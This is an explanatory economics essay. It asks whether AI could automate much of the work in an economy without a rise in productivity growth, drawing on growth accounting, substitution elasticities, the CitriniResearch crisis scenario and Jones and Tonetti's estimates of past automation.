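# Can large-scale automation happen without rapid productivity growth? Baumol bottlenecks and the economics of AI

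## What counts as large-scale automation, and what is productivity growth?

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over a large share of paid work while the economy keeps growing at roughly its usual pace. These two forecasts seem to conflict, because a country that produces more with far fewer workers has, by definition, raised its output per worker. Whether both can come true depends on how we define automation (the shift of work from people to machines or software) and productivity (how much an economy produces per unit of input).

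Nearly eight in ten US adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to a Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In a YouGov poll (2026), more Americans said AI would hurt the economy than said it would help. Economists hold a milder version of these views. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the economists expected growth of about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without it, and roughly 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050. An extra percentage point a year is a lot of money, but it is less than most people would guess for an economy where machines outperform humans at most tasks.

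### Tasks, jobs and displacement

Economists who study automation start from the task, a unit of work such as reviewing a contract. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. A person or a machine can do each of these tasks, and automation happens when a task passes from people to machines or software. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, distinguish automation from a better drill, which makes a worker faster but leaves the drilling to the worker, and from new inventory software that replaces older software. A task that AI could do counts as automated only once firms hand it over.

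A job is a bundle of tasks. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours of a forty-hour week reviewing contracts, and software takes over the reviewing. A quarter of the job has been automated, but the lawyer is still employed. An office with four such lawyers and a fixed amount of work now needs only three, though it may keep all four if cheaper reviews bring in more clients. Someone who only reviewed contracts would have no tasks left. Automating a sector means having machines take over work across most of its jobs, as reapers, tractors and combine harvesters did in farming.

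Displacement is the loss of tasks to machines. It differs from unemployment because displaced workers may move to other tasks, including new ones in which people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson describes two other ways workers can stay employed. Higher productivity lowers prices, so people buy more of the product, and sectors with slower productivity growth can hire the workers whom faster ones shed.

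Workers may also stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate then excludes them because it counts only people who are searching for a job. In the economists' forecasts for the rapid-AI world, summarized on the Forecasting Research Institute's page for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI accounting for about half of the drop. Unemployment reaches only 6%, so most of the change would not appear in the unemployment rate.

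### What the growth figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of what a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is the increase in that value after adjusting for inflation. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Output growth roughly equals growth in hours worked plus growth in labour productivity. For example, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US business output outside farming has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019, with hours worked growing by 0.4% and output per hour by 2.3%.

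The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, where capital means machines, buildings and software. A firm that increases output only by buying more machines therefore raises its labour productivity but not its TFP.

A small firm illustrates the differences. Ten people review contracts. In a year they work 20,000 hours and review 20,000 contracts at $100 each, so the firm produces $2 million of output. Wages, at $60 an hour, come to $1.2 million, and the other $800,000 pays for the office, computers and software. TFP is output divided by the cost of labour and capital at these starting prices, which is exactly 1 here. Each row below changes one thing from this starting point.

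| What happens | Output | Hours | Output per hour | Labour share | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00m | 20,000 | $100 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Ten more workers, with equipment to match | $4.00m | 40,000 | $100 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 10% more equipment and software, same workers | $2.08m | 20,000 | $104 | 58% | 1.00 |
| Better organisation of the work; wages rise 10% | $2.20m | 20,000 | $110 | 60% | 1.10 |
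| Owner cuts wages to $55 an hour | $2.00m | 20,000 | $100 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Software takes 4,000 hours and costs as much as the wages it replaces | $2.00m | 16,000 | $125 | 48% | 1.00 |

Doubling the firm doubles its contribution to GDP and does nothing for productivity. Adding equipment for the same workers is capital deepening, a rise in capital per hour worked, and its effect follows a standard formula:

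growth in labour productivity ≈ (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in TFP

With a capital share of 40%, 10% more equipment adds 4% to output per hour. Only the better organisation raises TFP.

The last row matters most for the puzzle. The firm has automated a fifth of its work, its output per hour has risen by 25%, and its labour share has fallen by twelve points. But it has saved no money, because the software costs the same $240,000 as the two workers who left. If the software had cost $200,000, the firm would have saved $40,000 and TFP would have risen by 2%. More generally, Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the productivity gain from automation is proportional to the cost saving. They call technologies that displace workers while saving little "so-so technologies", and give automated customer service as an example. The 25% rise is for one firm, and the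 effect on the whole country's output per hour depends on what the two former employees do next.

Output per hour across a whole economy can grow almost entirely through capital deepening. In the US it rose by 1.1% a year between 1973 and 1981, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* attributes 1.0 percentage points of that to extra capital per hour and none to TFP. AI could raise output per hour through capital deepening, TFP growth, or both. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the field, shows the two effects in a diagram. Firms accumulate AI as another kind of capital and move along the existing curve that relates capital to output, or AI improves how they combine all their inputs and shifts the curve up.

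### Substitutes and complements

Arguments about AI and growth depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers or firms replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, people buy σ% more of it relative to the other.

Butter and margarine are substitutes. Suppose a caterer spends $50 on each, σ is 3, and the price of margarine halves. The caterer's ratio of margarine to butter then rises eightfold (2 to the power of 3), and the caterer spends about $80 of the same $100 on margarine. Surgery and anaesthesia are complements, because an operation needs both. Suppose a hospital spends $50 on each, σ is 0.2, and the price of anaesthesia halves. The hospital's ratio of anaesthesia to surgery then rises by only about 15%, and the hospital spends about $36 of the same $100 on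 anaesthesia and $64 on surgery, whose price has not changed.

When σ is 1, a fall in one price leaves the split of spending unchanged. When σ is above 1, whatever gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending. When it is below 1, spending shifts toward whatever has not improved. This shift is the root of Baumol's cost disease, the economist William Baumol's explanation of why services with slow productivity growth keep getting relatively more expensive. For labour and capital within an industry, Acemoglu and Restrepo use an estimate of 0.8, which makes the two mild complements. For tasks, a σ below 1 means that cheap, plentiful output at one task cannot make up for a shortage at another. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model AI and growth, call the tasks in short supply "weak links"; others call them bottlenecks.

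### How fast is rapid, and how large is large-scale?

As a benchmark, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts US labour productivity growth at 2.2% a year since 1947 and 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. Syverson puts it at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and nearly 3% a year during the boom of 1995 to 2004, when firms were putting computers and the internet to use. After ten years, output per hour is about 16% higher at 1.5% annual growth, 24% higher at 2.2% and 34% higher at 3%.

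The Bureau also breaks down growth in each period by source, in percent a year. The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 1948–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–81 | 1981–97 | 1997–2005 | 2005–18 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| From TFP | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| From capital per hour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
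| From workers' skills and experience | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Periods of fast and slow productivity growth differ mostly in TFP growth. The productivity chapter of the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) attributes about 65% of the slowdown after the mid-2000s to slower TFP growth and about a third to weaker growth in capital per worker.

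A reasonable threshold for "rapid" is therefore growth of 3% a year or more, sustained for most of a decade. The duration matters because single years can mislead. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* series, output per hour grew by 3.6% in 2009, during a deep recession, because employers cut hours faster than output fell. In 2011 it did not grow at all. The United States averaged about 3% for a quarter of a century after the Second World War. People who talk about an AI-driven explosion in growth have far higher numbers in mind.

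"Large-scale" has no official definition. A workable one is that machines take over at least a fifth of today's work, measured in hours, within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced US demand for labour by about 0.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, and by about 1.1% a year in manufacturing. The threshold is therefore roughly three times the recent national pace and twice that of manufacturing, though the comparison is rough because their method infers automation from changes in industries' labour shares and probably understates it. Some forecasts go well past this threshold. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year.

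By these yardsticks, the economists' forecast for a rapid-AI world combines moderate automation with rapid productivity growth, close to the reverse of the popular pairing. Ten million lost jobs are only about 6% of the present US labour force, spread over some 25 years. That is well short of a fifth in ten years, although job losses can understate automation, as in the case of the lawyer who kept three-quarters of a job. The forecast fall in participation from 62.6% to 55% would reduce hours worked by about half a percent a year. GDP growth of 3.5% would therefore need labour productivity to grow by about 4% a year if the adult population stayed constant, and by somewhat less if it grew.

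The harder combination to explain is machines taking over a fifth or more of today's work within ten years while output per hour grows no faster than its long-run rate of 2.2% a year. People who expect something like this could be right for one of three reasons. Automation may be much slower than they imagine, taking several decades, so that the gain in any single year is small. Machines may cost nearly as much as the workers they replace, so that automating a lot of work saves little. Or the tasks and sectors that still depend on people may be bottlenecks that limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. For this last reason, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

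## If machines replace many workers quickly, must output per hour jump?

Suppose machines take over a fifth of a country's working hours, the displaced workers find no other work, and output stays the same. The country now uses four hours of work for output that used to take five, so output per hour has risen by 25%. In general, when a fraction h of working hours disappears and output holds steady, output per hour is multiplied by 1/(1 − h), which here is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

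Whether this counts as a boom depends on how long it takes. A 25% rise over five years is 4.6% a year, well above the 3.3% the US averaged in its best stretch since the Second World War. Over ten years it is 2.3% a year, close to the long-run average. Over twenty years it is 1.1% a year, slower than in the sluggish 2010s.

All three cases assume that GDP does not grow, but most people who expect mass job loss also expect the economy to keep growing. If GDP grows by 2% a year while a fifth of working hours disappears, output per hour has to grow by 6.7% a year over five years, 4.3% over ten or 3.1% over twenty. So a forecast that machines will put a fifth of workers out of a job within a decade while GDP keeps growing at its usual rate implies a productivity boom.

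If output stays the same, a given cut in total working hours raises output per hour by the same amount whether people lose their jobs or work shorter weeks. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same number of working hours. Either would raise output per hour by 67%. He also calculated that yearly hours per worker have fallen by about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. A cut of that size spread over a century and a half adds only about 0.3% a year to output per hour.

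If the lost hours of work are not replaced, output per hour can grow slowly only if total output falls. If productivity grew 1.5% a year and hours fell by a fifth, GDP would be about 14% smaller after five years. If output per hour did not rise at all, GDP would fall by the full fifth.

### When displaced workers find other jobs

Most people who lose a job eventually find another, and the effect on productivity then depends on what they produce there. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each produce $100 an hour, or $10,000 an hour in total. Machines take over the work of 20 of them and produce the same $2,000 an hour. If the 20 find new jobs where they still produce $100 an hour each, total output rises to $12,000 an hour and output per hour worked rises to $120. If they produce only $25 an hour each in the new jobs, output per hour worked rises to just $105.

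| The displaced fifth of workers | Total output | Output per hour | Growth in output per hour, a year, over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay jobless | no change | +25% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Find jobs and produce as much as before | +20% | +20% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Find jobs and produce half as much | +10% | +10% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Find jobs and produce a quarter as much | +5% | +5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

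These figures count only the automated fifth of the economy, so any improvement in the rest would add to them. Output per hour rises most when the displaced workers stay jobless, which is the worst outcome for them and for total output. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise distinguishes raising output per hour by producing more from raising it by producing the same amount in fewer hours.

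In the bottom row, fast automation and slow productivity growth can coexist. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), a fictional account of an AI-driven crisis by an investment research firm, describes a product manager who loses her $180,000-a-year job and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. If pay is a fair guide to what people produce, she now produces a quarter of what she did. She may add even less to total output, because each new driver takes some rides from drivers already on the road.

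Displaced workers could still find work even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage, the economist Brian Albrecht argues in the Economic Forces newsletter post *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). Suppose AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and 10 times as good at in-person care. When AI does the care that a person could do in an hour, it gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who does the same care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This works as long as AI capacity is scarce enough that using it for care means doing less coding. The argument doesn't guarantee any minimum level of wages, and Albrecht accepts that they may fall.

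### What has to happen to wages

Total pay is the average hourly wage times hours worked, so dividing both total pay and the value of output by hours gives

labour share = real hourly wage ÷ output per hour

which rearranges to

output per hour = real hourly wage ÷ labour share

For the contract-review firm from earlier, that is $60 ÷ 0.60 = $100 before the software arrived and $60 ÷ 0.48 = $125 afterwards.

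In growth rates, the relationship becomes

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in real wages − growth in the labour share

The economist Jared Bernstein uses a rearranged version in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, where the change in the labour share equals pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. This is true by definition, so it holds under any theory about AI.

Suppose automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 45% in five years. The share then loses a quarter of its value, or about 5.6% a year. If productivity grows by only 1.5% a year, real wages have to fall by about 4% a year. After five years, an average real wage of $60 an hour would have fallen by 19%, to about $48.50. Productivity would have to grow by 5.9% a year to keep real wages constant.

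The US labour share is already falling, and the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) describes its current level as the lowest since the war. It fell from 55.3% to 54.1% in the year to mid-2026, according to Scheid (2026) of S&P Global. The example above needs a drop two and a half times as large every year for five years.

The measured labour share depends partly on how income is reported. Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attributing about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share to tax changes, which led many owners of professional firms to report their earnings as profit. The wage in the formula is an average, so the typical worker can do worse than it suggests if high earners pull it up. "Real" here means adjusted for the prices of what the country produces, which can differ from the prices workers pay in shops.

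Falling wages also slow automation. A machine that does an hour's work for $50 saves a firm $10 when the wage is $60, but loses it $1.50 when the wage is $48.50. If wages fall by a fifth, many firms therefore lose their reason to automate.

Mass automation can coincide with slow productivity growth in only a few ways. If the displaced workers stay jobless, slow productivity growth implies that GDP shrinks. If they find work, they have to add little output in their new jobs, which usually means lower pay for them and for the people they now compete with. Or the machines may cost almost as much as the workers they replaced, because building and running them uses much of the labour they free.

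### The Citrini scenario

CitriniResearch published its story on 22 February 2026 as a memo dated June 2028. It called the story a scenario, not a prediction, but shares in several of the companies named fell within days. In the story, unemployment has reached 10.2%, the US stock market is 38% below its peak, and the labour share has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

In CitriniResearch's crisis scenario, AI agents become capable enough to replace office workers, companies lay people off, and profits rise at first. One company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and automate further to protect their margins. CitriniResearch calls this a loop "with no natural brake". It also coins the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears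 in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy.

The loop is powerful because the white-collar workers who lose their jobs do much of the spending. By CitriniResearch's figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. In CitriniResearch's scenario, savings delay the effect by two or three quarters, but the US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Soon after, highly paid borrowers with excellent credit are struggling with their mortgages.

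CitriniResearch's scenario is a poor test of whether mass job loss can come with slow productivity growth, because output per hour in it grows at rates last seen in the 1950s. The wage formula also holds in the scenario. The labour share falls from 56% to 46% in four years, or about 4.8% a year, so with productivity growth of 3% real wages must fall by about 2% a year, and they do fall in the scenario.

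The recession does not change this. If unemployment rises from its early 2026 level of 4.3% to 10.2% and the labour force stays the same size, employment falls by about 6%. Even if GDP shrinks by 3%, output per worker rises by about 3%. GDP also fell while productivity rose in the 2009 recession.

### Does the spending disappear?

A recession caused by automation would matter a great deal even if productivity were high. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formalizes the idea. In one of its examples, scaled to dollars, a firm saves $70 by replacing a worker who costs $100 with AI that does the same task for $30. The worker used to spend half of that pay on the industry's products. A new job or benefits replace only 30% of the lost income, so the industry loses $35 in sales, half of the remaining $70.

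A firm with many competitors bears almost none of that $35 itself. Each further task costs more to automate than the last, and the firm continues until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $70. If all the firms in the industry could agree on a limit, they would stop at $35. Without an agreement, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits, even though every owner can see what is happening. The excess automation grows with competition and disappears under a monopoly.

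In the basic version of this model, owners spend none of their income in the industry and wages are fixed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions, and the excess automation remains. Output in the basic version never falls, because each task yields one unit whether a person or a machine does it. The missing demand lowers prices and profits instead. If the firms automate half their tasks, output per remaining worker doubles. The model supports the worry that companies will automate too much, but it gives no reason to expect slow productivity growth.

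Critics of CitriniResearch first challenged its idea of "ghost GDP". Albrecht points out that every dollar of output is income to somebody, so if a data centre does the work of 10,000 office workers, someone owns what it produces. The owners either spend that income or save it, and savings fund investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, made the same argument from the spending side of the accounts, noting that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must have risen too.

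They are right that output cannot stay high while total spending collapses. A recession is still possible, because output, income and spending can all fall together. The three were equal in 1929 and again in 1933, when all were far lower. This identity contradicts the idea of "ghost GDP" and CitriniResearch's claim that in 2028 "the output is still there", but it doesn't determine whether spending would hold up.

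That depends on what the owners of AI do with their gains. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 40 cents. If ten percentage points of national income move from workers to owners, as in the scenario, consumer spending falls by 5% of GDP. In February 2026 Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 2% of GDP, so it would have to rise to about 7% to fill the gap by itself. Much of that investment would also go to imports. Fortune (2026) reported that net US imports of the large computers used for AI were running at $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. GDP counts an imported server as investment and then subtracts the same amount as an import, so buying one adds nothing to US GDP.

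Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, thinks the plausible version of the risk is that the gains go to a few technology firms that save their profits, causing demand and employment to fall (*On that AI "doom loop"*, 2026). He also thinks CitriniResearch overlooks the people who gain from AI. When AI agents take business from travel agencies, for example, the agencies have less to spend, but travellers have more.

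Albrecht calls this price mechanism the brake that CitriniResearch says is missing. As AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. The argument is convincing for a single industry, and most past automation played out this way. It is weaker when prices and wages fall across the whole economy, because people's incomes fall but their mortgage payments don't. Falling prices can then make a slump worse for a while, which is one reason central banks try to avoid deflation.

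Citadel Securities argues that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and that the extra demand would push up its price. Once AI costs more than a person for some task, firms stop replacing people at that task. If this happens, displacement and the rise in output per hour would both be slower than in the scenario.

The remaining argument is about who gets the money. Output per hour could rise quickly while wages stagnate, as happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a period the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this as the more careful case for CitriniResearch's worry. By the wage formula, if wages stagnate, the labour share falls exactly as fast as productivity rises.

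### Could interest rates and government spending fix it?

In its scenario, CitriniResearch argues that cutting interest rates would not help, because an AI agent could still do a $180,000 manager's job for $200 a month. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, raised a related concern in a speech (Federal Reserve 2026). She said that a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom may not indicate slack, meaning idle capacity that more spending would put to use. Lower rates might then raise inflation without bringing the jobs back, and education and workforce policy could do more good. Her colleague Michael Barr had described an extreme form of this, a "jobless boom" that leaves many people "essentially unemployable" (Lichtenberg 2026).

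An economy is unlikely, however, to have both Cook's problem and CitriniResearch's in severe form. If lower rates would cause inflation, people are already spending about as much as the economy can supply, so demand has not collapsed. If demand has collapsed and prices are falling, as CitriniResearch describes, the central bank can cut rates without worrying much about inflation. The displaced manager may not get the old job back in either case, but cheaper credit can still support the spending that other people's jobs depend on.

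Interest rates can fall only to about zero, and after that governments have to support demand. Shearing suggests taxing the excess profits and spending the proceeds. A shortfall of 5% of GDP is large but manageable, since CitriniResearch itself notes that the US ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic. In CitriniResearch's scenario, federal revenue is 12% below forecast because most of it comes from taxing people's pay, and politicians argue over rival plans while the economy sinks. A long slump therefore depends on the government failing to act for years. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, reached a similar view in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He saw two vaguely plausible ways for an AI boom to crash the economy, thought neither very likely, and added that governments know how to respond.

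Supporting incomes would not stop firms from automating too much, if Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right. They compared six remedies, including retraining, giving workers shares in their companies, taxes on capital income and a universal basic income. A basic income makes people better off in their model, but a firm still saves just as much by replacing a worker. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result, brings automation down to the level firms would choose if they decided together.

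### Can better automation make a country poorer?

Economists usually assume that automation cannot lower output. Korinek and Suh (2024) prove a version of this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, automating more tasks raises output if there is enough capital to make use of the automation. Otherwise output stays the same, because firms don't use machines that gain them nothing.

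Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, constructs a counterexample. One firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer, and it has a fixed stock of 50 units of capital. It can use that capital with an old technology that needs workers or a new one that doesn't. With the old technology, the firm employs about 20 units of labour, produces about 95 units of output, and pays roughly 44 of those units in wages.

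As automation improves, the firm doesn't use it until the new technology makes slightly more than one unit of output per unit of capital. The firm then starts to switch, and by 1.2 units it employs nobody. It now produces 60 units, about 35 fewer than before, but saves 44 in wages, so its profit has risen while the economy has shrunk by more than a third. At the lowest point the drop is about 40%, which Barkan compares with a 30% fall in US GDP during the Great Depression.

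The result depends on the lack of competition. An employer with no rivals has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so it hires fewer people than competing firms would and is quicker to let them go. The loss of output is also temporary if the technology keeps improving. In this example, output returns to its old level once each unit of automated capital makes about 1.9 units. Barkan says the model is too simple to describe a real economy, and for some parameter values no drop occurs. Real markets lie somewhere between a single employer and perfect competition, so it is unclear how large the effect might be in practice.

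Even in this economy, mass automation does not come with slow productivity growth. When the new technology makes 1.1 units of output per unit of capital, the firm has cut its workforce from about 20 to fewer than 4. Output has fallen by about a third, but output per worker has more than tripled.

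## When has automation come with slow productivity growth?

US farms shed almost all their workers during the twentieth century without setting off a national productivity boom. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and about 2% did in 2000, yet, as Jones points out, US growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. This is partly because the gains were spread over a century. If feeding the country takes 40 of every 100 workers at first and only two a century later, 38 can move to other work. If each of them produces as much there as the average worker, output per worker ends up 38% higher, which is only 0.3% a year.

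Farm TFP grew by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, which multiplied it about tenfold. But this took generations, and farming was becoming a small part of the economy.

### Seventy years of automation in US business

Something similar may have happened across the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share of the tasks fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. At that rate, machines take over roughly a sixth of the remaining human tasks each decade, a little less than the fifth that would count as large-scale. TFP grew by an ordinary 1.2% a year over the same period.

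The TFP figure comes from official statistics, but the automation figures come from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool to list up to 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. They then averaged the estimates, giving every task equal weight. They call this a "heroic measurement" and have not yet repeated the queries often enough to say how much the answers vary. They also told the tool to list only tasks that people already did in the mid-twentieth century, so the 81% excludes tasks that have appeared since.

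### Why a firm can automate and gain nothing

A firm pays a person $60 to review a contract. Software that could do the same job costs $80, but it gets a little cheaper every year. The firm switches when the software's price falls to $60. It may have automated a fifth of its work that day, but its costs are the same as the day before, so its TFP is too. Jones and Tonetti prove that this holds for a whole economy. As long as the cost of machines falls smoothly, firms switch when the two costs are equal, and the switching itself adds nothing to TFP.

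The gain comes later, because the software keeps improving and the reviewer mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US business, machines have got better at their tasks at least 3.6% a year faster than people have. If wages and the price of machines stay the same, a review that cost $60 on the day of the switch costs about $42 ten years later and $29 after twenty. In their accounting,

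TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how fast machines improve − how fast people improve)

For US business, that is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of progress, is roughly zero. Jones and Tonetti defend this by arguing that a college graduate working without a computer today would probably not be much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate was in 1950. The official figures already exclude gains from more schooling.

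Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving at the historical rate. Tasks are complements in their model (σ is 0.3), so as machines became cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42%. Further improvements in machines would then have made hardly any difference. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, with TFP rising by about 12% between 1950 and 2023 instead of about 140%.

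The 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which implies that TFP would have fallen without automation. The result depends much more on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, the estimated lead of machines over people drops from 3.6% a year to 0.1%, and the calculation no longer shows that automation contributed much. Jones and Tonetti give no percentage for that case. An error that large is plausible, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of displacement, 0.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, is less than half of ChatGPT's figure. However, their estimate measures the effect on demand for labour rather than counting tasks.

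The results have also changed between versions. According to a summary from Markus' Academy, a series of online economics talks, Jones and Tonetti said in February 2026 that automation accounted for "around half" of past growth. An earlier draft had machines improving at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, compared with 3 in the March version. TFP clearly grew slowly while firms automated a great deal, but how much of that growth automation caused is much less certain.

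The same method gives figures for individual sectors, from 1950 for agriculture and private business and from 1987 to 2017 for the rest.

| Sector | Human tasks automated, % a year | TFP growth, % a year | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0 | 3.3 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2 | 12.8 | 20% |
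| Motor vehicles | 2.4 | 1.7 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.6 | 1.7 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 3.2 | 1.8 | 50% |

Carmakers come closest to the combination of fast automation and slow productivity growth that many people expect from AI. For thirty years, they automated more than a fifth of their remaining human tasks each decade, while their TFP grew by 1.7% a year. The software and publishing industry automated faster and had almost the same TFP growth, but it is a weaker example because its firms also added a lot of capital. Its output per hour, adjusted for changes in the labour share, grew by 4.6% a year, compared with 2.9% for carmakers.

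Machines can also spread slowly for reasons other than cost. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, describe how early twentieth-century factories kept the layout of a water mill, with every machine powered by one central shaft. Owners could rearrange their factories into assembly lines only in the 1910s, when small electric motors let each machine run independently. The productivity gains arrived about thirty years after the invention. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to need a similar reorganisation of work, but they think the thirty-year delay is nearly over because machine learning took off in the 1990s.

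### Machines that save little

Automation can be quick and still add little if the machines cost nearly as much as the people, which is what Acemoglu and Restrepo mean by so-so technologies. A result in growth accounting named after the economist Charles Hulten gives the approximate size of the gain:

TFP gain ≈ the tasks' share of total costs × the proportional saving on them

If machines take over tasks that make up a third of all costs and do them 5% more cheaply, TFP rises by 1.7%. Over ten years that is less than 0.2% a year, which would be hard to spot in the statistics. With a saving of 30%, the same automation would add 10%, or about 1% a year. These estimates use Hulten's rule, which is reliable for small savings but needs correcting for very large ones, because they change how much people spend on each task.

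If machines cut the cost of the tasks they take over by only 5%, their effect on wages depends on whether the country builds enough of them. Suppose they can do a fifth of all work, which is 12% of total costs if workers receive 60% of income, and the country builds as many as firms want at an unchanged price. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and firms expand. Output per hour rises by about 25% and machinery per hour worked by about 60%, but TFP rises by only 0.6%. Machine owners earn the same return on each machine as before, so competition passes the saving on to workers. Wages rise by a little over 1%, and the labour share falls from 60% to about 49%.

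If the country builds no extra machines, firms compete for the existing ones. Machines become more expensive to use and wages fall until the 5% advantage is gone. Wages only have to fall by about 2% for this to happen, so firms stop automating soon after they start.

So-so machines can therefore replace people on a large scale only if the country invests heavily in them, and that investment raises output per hour. Small cost savings explain slow TFP growth well, but they explain slow growth in output per hour mainly when making and running the machines takes a lot of labour, so that much of the labour saved in one firm is needed in another.

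The US appears to have automated since 1980 with only small productivity gains. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised US output by 14.4% between 1980 and 2016, or about 0.4% a year, but raised the average real wage by only 0.5% in total. They estimate that the cost savings from automation were worth 3% of TFP over those 36 years, and they think the country lost most of that gain.

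The reason is that some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or a licensing rule. Economists call this extra pay a rent. Suppose a worker earns $81 an hour in such a job and could earn $60 in another. A machine that does the work for $57 an hour saves the firm $24. The country gains only $3, because the machine uses $57 of resources while the worker adds $60 of output in the other job. The remaining $21 is the worker's lost rent, which goes to the firm's customers or owners. A machine costing $65 an hour would still save the firm $16, but it would leave the country $5 worse off.

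Firms have the strongest reason to automate these well-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as education and age. In the groups most exposed to automation, they found that wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where they expect the jobs with rents to be. Exposed workers also moved out of the kinds of jobs that people rarely quit. On average, the lost jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that this effect cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation, leaving 0.3% to 1.3% over the whole period. Without it, the average real wage would have risen by 4.5%.

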